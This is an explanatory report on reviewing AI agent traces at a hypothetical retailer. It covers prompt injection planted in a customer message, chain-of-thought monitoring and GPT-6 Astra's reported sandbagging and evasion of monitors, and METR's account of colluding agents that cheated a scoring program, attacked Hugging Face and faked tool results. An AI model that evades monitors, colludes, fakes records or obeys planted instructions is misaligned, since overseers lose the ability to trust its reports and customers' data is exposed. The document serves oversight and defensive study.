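The 8% from the outcome measure covers only harm that has already happened, while the 61% from the audit also includes actions that would break a policy if the agent carried them out. The paper defines residual risk as a share of risky runs, so the 61% doesn't mean that most of the agent's work broke the rules.

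The audit cost an estimated $0.0028 per action and usually took less than half a second. Even with ten audited actions per run, checking all 1,000 of Tarnbrook's weekly C and D runs would cost about $28. Collecting the approvals, recipients' details and data labels that the reviewer needs would probably cost much more.

### Missing actions

Suppose an infrastructure agent moves Tarnbrook's customer records to a new server. It makes a temporary unprotected copy, transfers the data, checks the result and stops without deleting the copy. It has permission for every call, so a reviewer who looks only for forbidden calls will miss the leftover copy.

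Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such missing steps unfulfilled obligations. They studied coding agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. Among runs whose code worked, these shares had each kind of problem:

| Model | Failed the security tests | Forbidden action | Missing required action |
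|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.77% | 30.00% | 56.92% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.82% | 33.52% | 45.60% |

Some runs had both problems. If every insecure run had at least one of them, about half of GLM-5.3's runs were insecure only because something was missing.

However, the distinction isn't always clear. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login but didn't add a check to reject expired sessions. Feng and colleagues count this as a missing action, but a reviewer could equally say that the agent built an insecure login. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the SusVibes runs, and another labeller might have divided them differently.

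They also built a test from 240 coding runs, half of which lacked at least one required action. Two experienced software engineers checked the answers. Of 14 existing models, the best found 48.97% of the missing actions, and none found the complete set in more than 10% of the faulty runs. Across five of the models, average recall was 43% when the agent stopped within four steps of creating the earliest obligation and 25% when it continued for more than 16 steps. ObligationGuard, a model trained for this task, found 57.52% of the missing actions.

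The lists were useful even though they were incomplete. When another coding agent tried to finish a task, ObligationGuard showed it which steps seemed to be missing, and the number of tasks the agent completed both correctly and securely rose from 12 to 28 out of 186. A general reminder to check for security problems raised the number only to 15.

Tarnbrook can catch some omissions with fixed rules, such as one that requires every temporary copy to be deleted within a day. But a trace with no deletion doesn't prove that the copy still exists. The recording software may have lost the call, or a nightly job may delete temporary files, so the reviewer has to check the server.

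### Good results from a flawed process

A run can also reach the right result in a way that would be risky to repeat. Suppose Tarnbrook's shop is slow, and an agent restarts servers and changes settings at random until the shop recovers. The same approach could take the shop offline next time.

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such runs among coding agents. They labelled each step as exploring, implementing, verifying or organising the work. For each of 47 tasks, they merged several successful runs, excluding the one being scored, into a branching map of known solutions. They scored each run from 0 to 100, mainly by how much of a known solution it covered and how sensibly it moved from one kind of step to the next.

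Of 1,136 runs that passed their tests, 122 (10.7%) scored below 47 and counted as "Lucky Passes". The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent kept trying until something passed |
| Incomplete | 41 | It made a partial fix that the tests didn't catch |
| Unverified | 19 | It made a quick change without checking it |
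| Different but valid | 15 | It took an unusual route that worked |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | It searched at length without a clear focus |

The 15 valid alternatives shouldn't be counted as flawed runs, and without them the share falls to 9.4%. The boundary at 47 is also somewhat arbitrary, because Sahoo and colleagues took it from a related score with a different formula. The incomplete fixes are more serious than the wasted steps, because the code may still be faulty.

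This study and the one on missing actions both cover coding agents, whose work comes with automatic tests, so their percentages don't apply to refunds or CRM edits. For customer service, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that Cao and colleagues found broken procedures, like those described in the previous section, in 27–78% of the successful runs they examined on τ-bench.

Tool calls are good evidence of this kind of fault because repeated attempts and skipped checks appear directly in the trace. Tarnbrook could build a map of normal refunds from thousands of past runs, but not of an unusual server repair that an agent has performed only once.

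### Comparing the trace with other records

Reviewers need evidence from outside the trace to find out what a call changed. For example, they can copy the relevant data before and after the run and compare the copies. The comparison can reveal changes made by hidden workflows, as well as partial updates that a tool reported as complete.

Liu and colleagues could do this easily in HarnessAudit because, outside its software-engineering tasks, each test run has its own small database. Of the 1,647 checks of task completion, 1,364 used fixed rules, such as a query on the final database. At Tarnbrook, a new run starts about every ten seconds and employees edit the same records, so a difference between two snapshots of the whole CRM system could come from another run or an employee. Copying only the records an agent is about to change, before and after the change, would be more practical, but it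 would miss changes elsewhere and any that happen after the second copy.

Another method is reconciliation, which compares the agent's calls with the receiving system's own log, much as Tarnbrook can do to check its risk labels. Suppose Tarnbrook's traces contain 400 refund calls in a week, and the payment program also lists 400 refunds. The totals agree, but matching the individual refunds reveals six problems:

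| Result in the trace | Payment program's list | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Refund paid | 396 | The call worked |
| Accepted | No refund | 2 | The payment failed later |
| Timed out | Refund paid | 2 | The reply got lost |
| No call | Refund paid | 2 | An employee or automatic rule paid it, or a trace is missing |

Matching is much more reliable if each refund has a unique reference that appears in both records and each agent has its own account. The software has to allow for delays, or it will report every recent refund as missing. For other systems, Gupta and colleagues warn that detailed database logs can be expensive and slow and often require extra access rights. A log may also list an automatic change under the workflow's name, so the reviewer has to trace it back to the agent's call.

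Reconciliation shows whether a refund happened but not whether it should have. The records for the toaster refund in the previous section would match, even though Tarnbrook paid it two weeks after the deadline.

Both methods require evidence that the agent can't edit. HarnessAudit records calls, messages and changes through channels outside the agents' control. It loads its rules only after the run ends, so the agents can't see them and adjust their behaviour. Append-only storage would protect Tarnbrook's records from later changes, but it can't supply a button's text or a script that nobody recorded.

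Secure evidence can also be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that agents usually fail by using a reasonable tool on the wrong record, but the low scores they cite count calls to record-handling tools that an agent's role didn't need or wasn't allowed to use. Using a suitable tool with the wrong customer number counts towards a different score. To recognise that mistake at Tarnbrook, a reviewer would need to know which customer the agent was meant to help.

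Reviewers can also replay a call in a separate copy of the system, where it can't affect real customers. In the marketing audit, Cong and colleagues replayed each flagged action and counted it only if fixed rules confirmed a breach. This removed some false alarms but couldn't find violations the reviewer hadn't flagged. The replay used the state the reviewer had reconstructed, so if the reviewer wrongly concluded that an approval was missing, the replay could confirm the mistake. A replay may also not reproduce a fault caused by a lost reply or by two agents editing a record at once.

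A copy is also useful for finding automatic rules before they cause trouble. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent changes records in nine linked tables and observes what else changes. The agent is warned that it can't discover a rule that reacts only to a table it never writes to. Tarnbrook could run similar tests on a copy of its CRM system and repeat them whenever the marketing team adds a rule. It would have to wait at least fifteen minutes after each change, or it would miss the discount email that goes to lapsed customers.

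## What tool calls show about an agent's reasons

Even a complete and accurate record of an agent's actions may not show why the agent took them. To keep a fault from recurring, Tarnbrook needs to know why it happened, because a change that removes one cause may not affect another.

Suppose Tarnbrook recalls one of its kettles because of a faulty switch. A manager asks the CRM agent to "prepare the contact list for the kettle recall in Spain". She wants a list of the 40 customers in Spain who bought that model. The agent reads her request, opens three customers' messages about the kettle, and exports every contact whose country is Spain. The file holds the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 4,000 people, and the agent saves it in a folder that Tarnbrook shares with its courier. It then reports that the list is ready.

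Nobody asked for 4,000 contacts. At least four explanations fit these calls:

| Explanation | What led to the export | Evidence that would support it | How to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The agent took the request to cover all customers in Spain | The same request leads to the same export in repeated runs, and a clearer one doesn't | Have managers name the product and the group of customers |
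| Over-broad query | The agent was looking for the kettle's buyers but left the product out of its search | The agent drops conditions from other searches too | Make the export tool show the number of contacts and stop above a limit |
| Planted instructions | One of the messages told the agent to export all Spanish contacts to the shared folder | The message contains that text, and the export stops when someone removes it | Block exports after an agent has read outside text, and search other tickets for the same text |
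| Knowing breach | Policy allowed only affected customers on the list, but checking who had bought the kettle would have taken many more calls | The agent's instructions included the policy, its reasoning mentions it, and it breaks the policy more often when compliance takes more work | Remove the export permission and examine other runs by the same version |

A knowing breach doesn't require consciousness or malice. It means that the model took the policy into account and exported the contacts anyway.

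Whatever the reason, Tarnbrook should delete the file at once and find out whether the courier opened it. The diagnosis can wait a little, but a wrong one could lead to the wrong fix. If a planted message caused the export and Tarnbrook responds by rewording its recall requests, the next planted message will probably work too.

Bayes' rule shows why the calls alone can't show which explanation is right. The rule multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A reviewer might start with 60% for an over-broad query, 30% for a misread instruction, 8% for planted instructions and 2% for a knowing breach. If these calls are equally likely under all four explanations, the percentages don't change. The reviewer then opens the three messages and finds one that tells AI agents to export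 all Spanish contacts. If planted instructions caused the export, such a text must be there, but under the other explanations the chance of finding one might be 1%. The probability of planted instructions therefore rises from 8% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.92 × 0.01), or about 90%.

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that the agent ignored the planted message and made an ordinary mistake. To test this, Tarnbrook could repeat the task in a copy of the CRM system, 20 times with the message and 20 times without it. If the agent exports all the Spanish contacts in 15 runs with the message and one without it, the message is very probably the main cause. Causes can also combine. For example, a planted message may work only when the manager's request is vague.

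Other evidence is harder to interpret. If the agent had reported "40 contacts exported", it might have been hiding the breach or might have overlooked the number in the tool's result.

### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A reader can use this text to distinguish between explanations that fit the same tool calls. Before the export, the agent might have written that recall notices go to everyone in Spain, that a customer's message asked for a full export, or that policy allowed exporting only buyers but checking the orders would take too long.

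However, the reasoning text is an incomplete record of the model's computation. A planted message could influence the agent without the agent mentioning it in its reasoning, so researchers have to measure how much the reasoning reveals.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. The study used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments in total, divided into three types:

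| Type | What the researchers did | What the monitor had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changed something in the agent's environment | Whether that change explains a change in behaviour |
| Process | Chose tasks with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Chose tasks where they could measure a property of the result, such as whether a coding agent had cheated | Whether the result has that property |

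The intervention tests come closest to Tarnbrook's problem, because they test whether the monitor can explain the behaviour as well as detect it.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers. One of OpenAI's scores is the square of the g-mean. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the evaluations, defines the g-mean for outcome-property tests as the geometric mean of recall and the share of negative cases the monitor leaves unflagged, so its square is recall × (1 − false-positive rate). A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

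Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Two large training runs with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, didn't noticeably reduce monitorability. But the results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low in one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals its attempts to please the user. OpenAI also warns that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

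Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped the monitor, but less when the monitor was given only the model's replies and not the new reasoning behind them. Reviewers should therefore be cautious about an agent's explanation after the event, such as the one the PocketOS agent gave for deleting the database.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

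OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card (OpenAI's detailed report on the model), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports decreases in the company's standard evaluations. According to The Stack, the card reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for Sol at most output lengths, so monitors that saw more than the model's reasoning also did worse.

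OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

The September statement is consistent with the December study, which compared kinds of evidence from the models available then. A monitor may still learn more from Astra's reasoning than from its actions. But the change shows that results for one model may not apply to the next. In an earlier study, OpenAI had concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitorability at the time. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that, across 12 models, the link between control and monitorability varied with the kind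 of control and the kind of evaluation.

Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was deeply worried by the decline because chain-of-thought monitoring has no good substitute. Other researchers are concerned about Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can do more of their processing without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

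Tarnbrook's reviewers get stronger evidence from what the agent's reasoning mentions than from what it omits. If the agent wrote that it was following a customer's message, they have good reason to investigate that message. They should still read the message when the reasoning doesn't mention it, particularly if the agent runs on a model whose reasoning tends to reveal little.

### Access to the reasoning

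A company that rents a model may not receive the model's full reasoning. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other developers in December 2025, it used three models from other developers that gave access to the full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. A company can run the Kimi and DeepSeek models on its own servers and store everything they write. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so its inclusion is weak evidence of what Anthropic's newer models return.

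Tarnbrook should check whether its provider supplies the full reasoning, a summary or neither for the exact model it uses, and record which of these each trace contains. A summary such as "the agent prepared the Spanish contact list" would fit all four explanations of the export.

The provider may have evidence that its customers lack. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers for signs of misaligned behaviour. But a provider wouldn't normally know that Tarnbrook's manager wanted only 40 contacts, so it could easily mistake the export for a routine task.

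### Signals from inside the model

Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Tatsat and Shater (2026) did this in *Beyond the Black Box* with two openly available models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each step, their software read the activations and broke them into features that people can label, such as "password formats and examples". Simple classifiers called probes then used these features to predict whether the step required a tool and, if so, whether the action was low, medium or high risk.

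| Result on new runs | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether the step required a tool | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Correct about the level of risk | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Score for always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions that the probe recognised | 71% | 69% |

Most actions were low-risk, so always answering "low risk" would have been almost as accurate as the risk probe, but would have missed every high-risk action. The probe's macro-F1, which gives the three risk levels equal weight and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.64 for GPT-OSS and 0.62 for Gemma.

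The tool-need probe can detect when an agent omits a call it needed to make, which a list of calls doesn't show. In a replay of 760 task episodes, GPT-OSS omitted the tool call in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. The probe adds less to a later review of calls that did happen, since the trace already shows them, but it could still help stop a risky call beforehand.

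Probes that used the raw activations predicted both properties better than probes that used the labelled features. Tatsat and Shater prefer the labelled features because people can inspect them. To test whether the features mattered, they removed ten of them in GPT-OSS, which changed the probe's prediction in four of ten steps. They note that this shows how the probe works but doesn't establish that those features caused the model to call a tool. So even if a feature labelled "account security" was active before the contact export, Tarnbrook couldn't conclude that the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

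*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* tested whether visible behaviour predicts failure as well as the model's internal uncertainty does. The internal signals were mainly the probabilities that a model assigns to the words it writes, which are easier to obtain than activations. The study covered 2,183 runs by agents built on five models.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* combined two visible signals. The first came from 31 simple measurements, such as the number of errors and repeated actions. For the second, software asked the agent ten times at each step what it intended, what it would do and what it expected to happen, then measured how much the answers differed. In one run, an agent had to set a date in January 2030 but kept clicking "Previous Month", which raised the first signal. Two steps later, the agent gave seven different targets for its next click across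 ten answers, which raised the second.

On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, the combined signals matched or beat the best competing method in all 15 comparisons, each covering one model and one measure of accuracy. On WebArena-Lite, they did so in nine of 15. Three comparisons on each benchmark involved Claude, which didn't supply the internal signals. Without those comparisons, the results are 12 of 12 on Online-Mind2Web and seven of 12 on WebArena-Lite.

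So a company without access to a model's internals can predict failures about as well as these methods do, but it needs the agent's written statements of intent and must pay for repeated queries. The study didn't compare visible signals with activation probes.

Predicting that a run will fail also doesn't establish the agent's motive. All four explanations of the contact export describe a run that went wrong, so a good predictor could give the run the same score whichever one is true. A knowing breach might look less suspicious than a mistake, because an agent that repeatedly chooses the same forbidden shortcut gives consistent answers.

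### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish the motives behind the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

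The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which they had to break into practice programs using specified weaknesses. An estimated 30–40% of the programs couldn't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many began looking for ways to cheat.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

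During the attack, agents downloaded private datasets, which might suggest that they were mainly after the answers. METR concluded that they seemed more interested in how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, often giving one agent several labels:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
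|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate in many cases. One investigator's short summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the scoring program as the most common reason but omits this caveat. The evidence supports that ranking better than the exact percentages.

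The agents falsely believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out. A reviewer who knew the real scoring rules but saw only the tool calls, without the agents' reasoning, would have struggled to explain why the agents kept looking for a way to cheat.

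METR was more confident that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. It found strong evidence of this in samples of 10–30 transcripts, and no cases in which agents decided that the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain. Searches of the transcripts found only a few weak examples, but METR couldn't rule out stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the model's report didn't make the deception clear. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. GPT-5.6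 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls or results that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect. The investigators also couldn't rerun the tasks with one detail changed, as Tarnbrook could with its contact export, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved.

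### Watched and unwatched behaviour

The agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why. The agents may have thought the scoring program wouldn't read their reasoning. If so, it might have been less revealing had they expected someone to look.

GPT-6 Astra shows that this concern is realistic. According to its system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, just telling the model about a chain-of-thought monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

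If an agent can tell when someone is watching, its good behaviour in watched runs is weak evidence of how it behaves when unwatched. If Tarnbrook added the sentence "a reviewer will read this run" to 300 runs and found no faults, it could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the fault rate in runs with that sentence is below about 1%. The rate in runs without it could still be much higher.

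Choosing traces at random after the runs have ended largely avoids this problem, because the agent can't predict which ones the reviewers will read. The problem remains if reviewers repeat the contact export in a copy of the CRM system, since an agent that recognises the copy as a test might export only the 40 buyers there but all 4,000 contacts in the live system.

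## How reliable the reviewers are

Random selection stops an agent from predicting which runs a person will read, but it doesn't help if that person misses the fault. The chance of catching a faulty run is its inclusion probability multiplied by the reviewers' recall, which is the share of the faulty runs they read that they recognise as faulty. A 1% sample read with 80% recall therefore catches 0.8% of faulty runs.

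Earlier examples assumed a recall of 60% for administrator changes and 80% for everything else. With the division of readings that Tarnbrook chose, the results differ greatly between strata:

| Stratum | Chance that a run is read | Recall | Share of faulty runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ticket notes) | 0.2% | 80% | 0.16% |
| B (CRM edits) | 1.7% | 80% | 1.3% |
| C (messages or money to customers) | 27.8% | 80% | 22% |
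| D (administrator changes) | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Even perfect reviewers would catch only 0.2% of the faulty runs in A, because they read so few of the runs. In D they already read every run, so Tarnbrook can catch more faults there only by improving how runs are reviewed, for example with better records or a second reader.

### When harmful runs are rare

Suppose that 60 of the week's 60,000 runs are harmful, and that Tarnbrook checks every run with the tuned gate from Zhang and colleagues. On their test runs, the gate had a recall of 72.8% and a false-positive rate of 5.9%. At Tarnbrook it would flag about 44 of the 60 harmful runs and about 3,540 of the 59,940 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are in fact harmful, is

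*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *π* is the share of runs that are harmful. The result is 1.2%. In the original test, 59 of the 63 flagged runs were unsafe, a precision of 94%. The gate is no worse at telling the two kinds of run apart at Tarnbrook, but there are far more harmless runs for it to flag by mistake.

The gate would flag six times as many runs as people can read, and reviewers would open about 80 harmless runs for every harmful one. Srikumar and Nguyen describe similar work in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout.

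The rates at Tarnbrook could differ considerably from those in the test. The 5.9% comes from four mistakes in 68 safe runs, so the true rate for similar runs could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 14%. That would mean between 1,000 and 8,600 false flags a week at Tarnbrook. Zhang and colleagues also kept only clear cases. They excluded, for example, runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe but didn't complete it. Tarnbrook would have to judge such borderline runs. But most of its runs are simple ticket notes, which should look less suspicious than office tasks in which simulated colleagues press the agent to do something unsafe.

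Longer runs are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a model reviewer wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless calls, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 2% of harmless runs with five calls and 11% of those with 30. A single word can also change the result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model's provider refused to process a trace because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and the refusal counted as a detection. When they removed the word, the provider no longer refused.

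### Ways to reduce the number of flags

The next table compares several ways to deal with the excess. In each case, reviewers read up to 600 runs, chosen at random if there are more, and recognise 80% of the harmful ones. Eight of the 60 harmful runs are in stratum C and one is in D.

| Method | Runs flagged | Harmful runs among them | Precision | Harmful runs that people find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
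| No flags, 600 random readings | None | None | None | 0.5 |
| Tuned gate, then a random sample of the flagged runs | 3,580 | 44 | 1.2% | 6 |
| Stricter threshold | 2,680 | 38 | 1.4% | 7 |
| Tuned gate, then a second automatic check | 750 | 39 | 5% | 25 |
| Model review of every action in C and D only | 124 | 7 | 6% | 6 |

Sampling the flagged runs is the simplest method. Precision is low, but reading a flagged run is about 12 times as likely to turn up a harmful one as reading a run drawn from all 60,000.

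Making the threshold stricter by dropping the rule that three "suspicious" verdicts flag a run brings little benefit. Without the rule, recall in the test would have been 63.0% and the false-positive rate 4.4%. The rule added eight correct flags and one false flag on the test runs, but two correct and five false flags on the validation runs, so Tarnbrook would have to choose the threshold using its own traces.

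The second check looks much better, but this assumes that it removes 80% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real system with two stages. A quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, examines each tool call, and the model then reasons at length about the flagged calls. The second stage reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% of calls, but raised the share of dangerous actions the system missed from 6.6% to 17%. Tarnbrook's second check would probably remove a smaller share of false flags than Anthropic's, because the tuned gate already includes a careful reading by a model.

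The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A second check of the same kind would probably repeat that mistake.

Using different rules for different strata is more practical. Reviewing every action in C and D takes only 124 readings and finds about as many harmful runs as sampling the gate's flags. The harmful runs in C and D are also likely to be the most damaging. Tarnbrook could also apply the stricter threshold to A and B and read 300 of the runs flagged there, which would find about three more harmful runs and leave 176 readings for random selection.

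### Agreement between people

All these figures assume that people can tell whether a run is faulty, but reviewers often disagree. In the signals study, Chen and colleagues measured how far their three expert annotators agreed on which traces were informative. They used Gwet's AC1, one of several coefficients of the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts' agreement score was 0.477, which is moderate on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Individual experts considered between 57% and 74% of traces informative. This 17-point spread is about twice the gap between signals and the length filter, so if a company has only one reader per trace, changing the reader might affect its results more than changing the method.

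For the 130 traces that all three experts considered informative, agreement on the main reason was much higher, at 0.829. Chen and colleagues conclude that the experts understood the traces similarly but had different thresholds for calling one informative. That is plausible, although the 130 traces exclude all those the experts disagreed about, which may also have been harder to explain. Tarnbrook could reduce this disagreement by giving its reviewers written examples of borderline runs, each with the correct verdict.

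Agreement is harder to interpret when faults are rare. Suppose two Tarnbrook reviewers read the same 600 runs and each reports ten faults, but only five are the same. They agree on 590 runs, or 98%. AC1 is also 0.98, while the older Cohen's kappa is 0.49, because the two coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. Both coefficients are less informative than the fact that the reviewers agreed on five of the 15 faults that at least one of them reported.

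Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. For *Canonical Procedural Actions*, two separate sessions of a language model labelled the agent's actions in 32 retail traces. The labels and their positions overlapped by 0.982 out of 1, but this fell to 0.798 when a match also required citing the same evidence. Merging all 24 labels into one raised the overlap to 0.986, so a scheme that didn't distinguish between actions at all would have scored slightly higher. Both sessions saw tool results cut off after 110 characters, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. The paper presents these scores as a measure of repeatability, not accuracy.

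In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had one model judge 125 coding actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. This suggests that a model reviewer's fault rate can depend heavily on its instructions, though it is weak evidence of how much people disagree.

### Fatigue and over-approval

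Reviewers also miss faults they would recognise if they were paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which people trust an automated result too much to check it, from decision fatigue, in which repeated requests lead people to approve by reflex.

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission to run its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

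Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make the model reviewer the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command couldn't harm anything of theirs. Real users of Claude Code may not be more careful. They approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, perhaps because people pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

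In the same study, people and the model tended to miss the same commands. People refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the model allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Combining human and model review would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also approve too much when they have few requests to consider. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software jobs supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

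| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Share of out-of-scope requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Participants who received fewer requests didn't judge them more strictly. The 66.8% isn't fully comparable with the other figures, because it covers only the actions that participants' own rules sent back to them. Some approvals were reasonable. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but which could hardly do harm. Still, 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the agent read private messages even though nothing in the task called for it.

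Poor information also makes reviewers less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Turan simulated what might happen if reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews, after which its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With *C* = 50, sending every action to the reviewer let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 72% of actions let through 22%. The result follows from the assumed decline, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers. The assumption that reviewers start out perfectly reliable is generous, given that Anthropic's testers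 refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions.

An attacker could try to exploit reviewers' fatigue by sending Tarnbrook hundreds of odd but harmless tickets before a harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect such attacks.

None of these studies measured people whose job is to read stored traces. Such reviewers don't have to interrupt other work and can see the whole run, so their recall may be much higher than 13.6%. But Tarnbrook has no good reason to assume it is 80%.

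Some precautions take little effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, re-examining old decisions, moving people between tasks, and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review. Tarnbrook should also shuffle the order of traces within each day. If reviewers always read the D runs last, fatigue could make those runs look safer than they are.

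### Model reviewers on benchmarks

Models don't get tired, but their accuracy as reviewers varies widely. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half containing misbehaviour and half harmless counterparts. The models missed from less than 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour, and those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The examples cover question answering, coding and reasoning, so the rates themselves don't apply to refunds or CRM edits.

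The results are more useful for designing a model reviewer. The models missed fewer open safety violations but raised more false alarms when Yang and colleagues required them to quote evidence. Training a small model on insecure code reduced the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero, but the trained model missed 86% of cases in which an agent exploited a loophole in a coding task. A company that trains a reviewer only on faults it already knows about could similarly make the reviewer worse at finding others.

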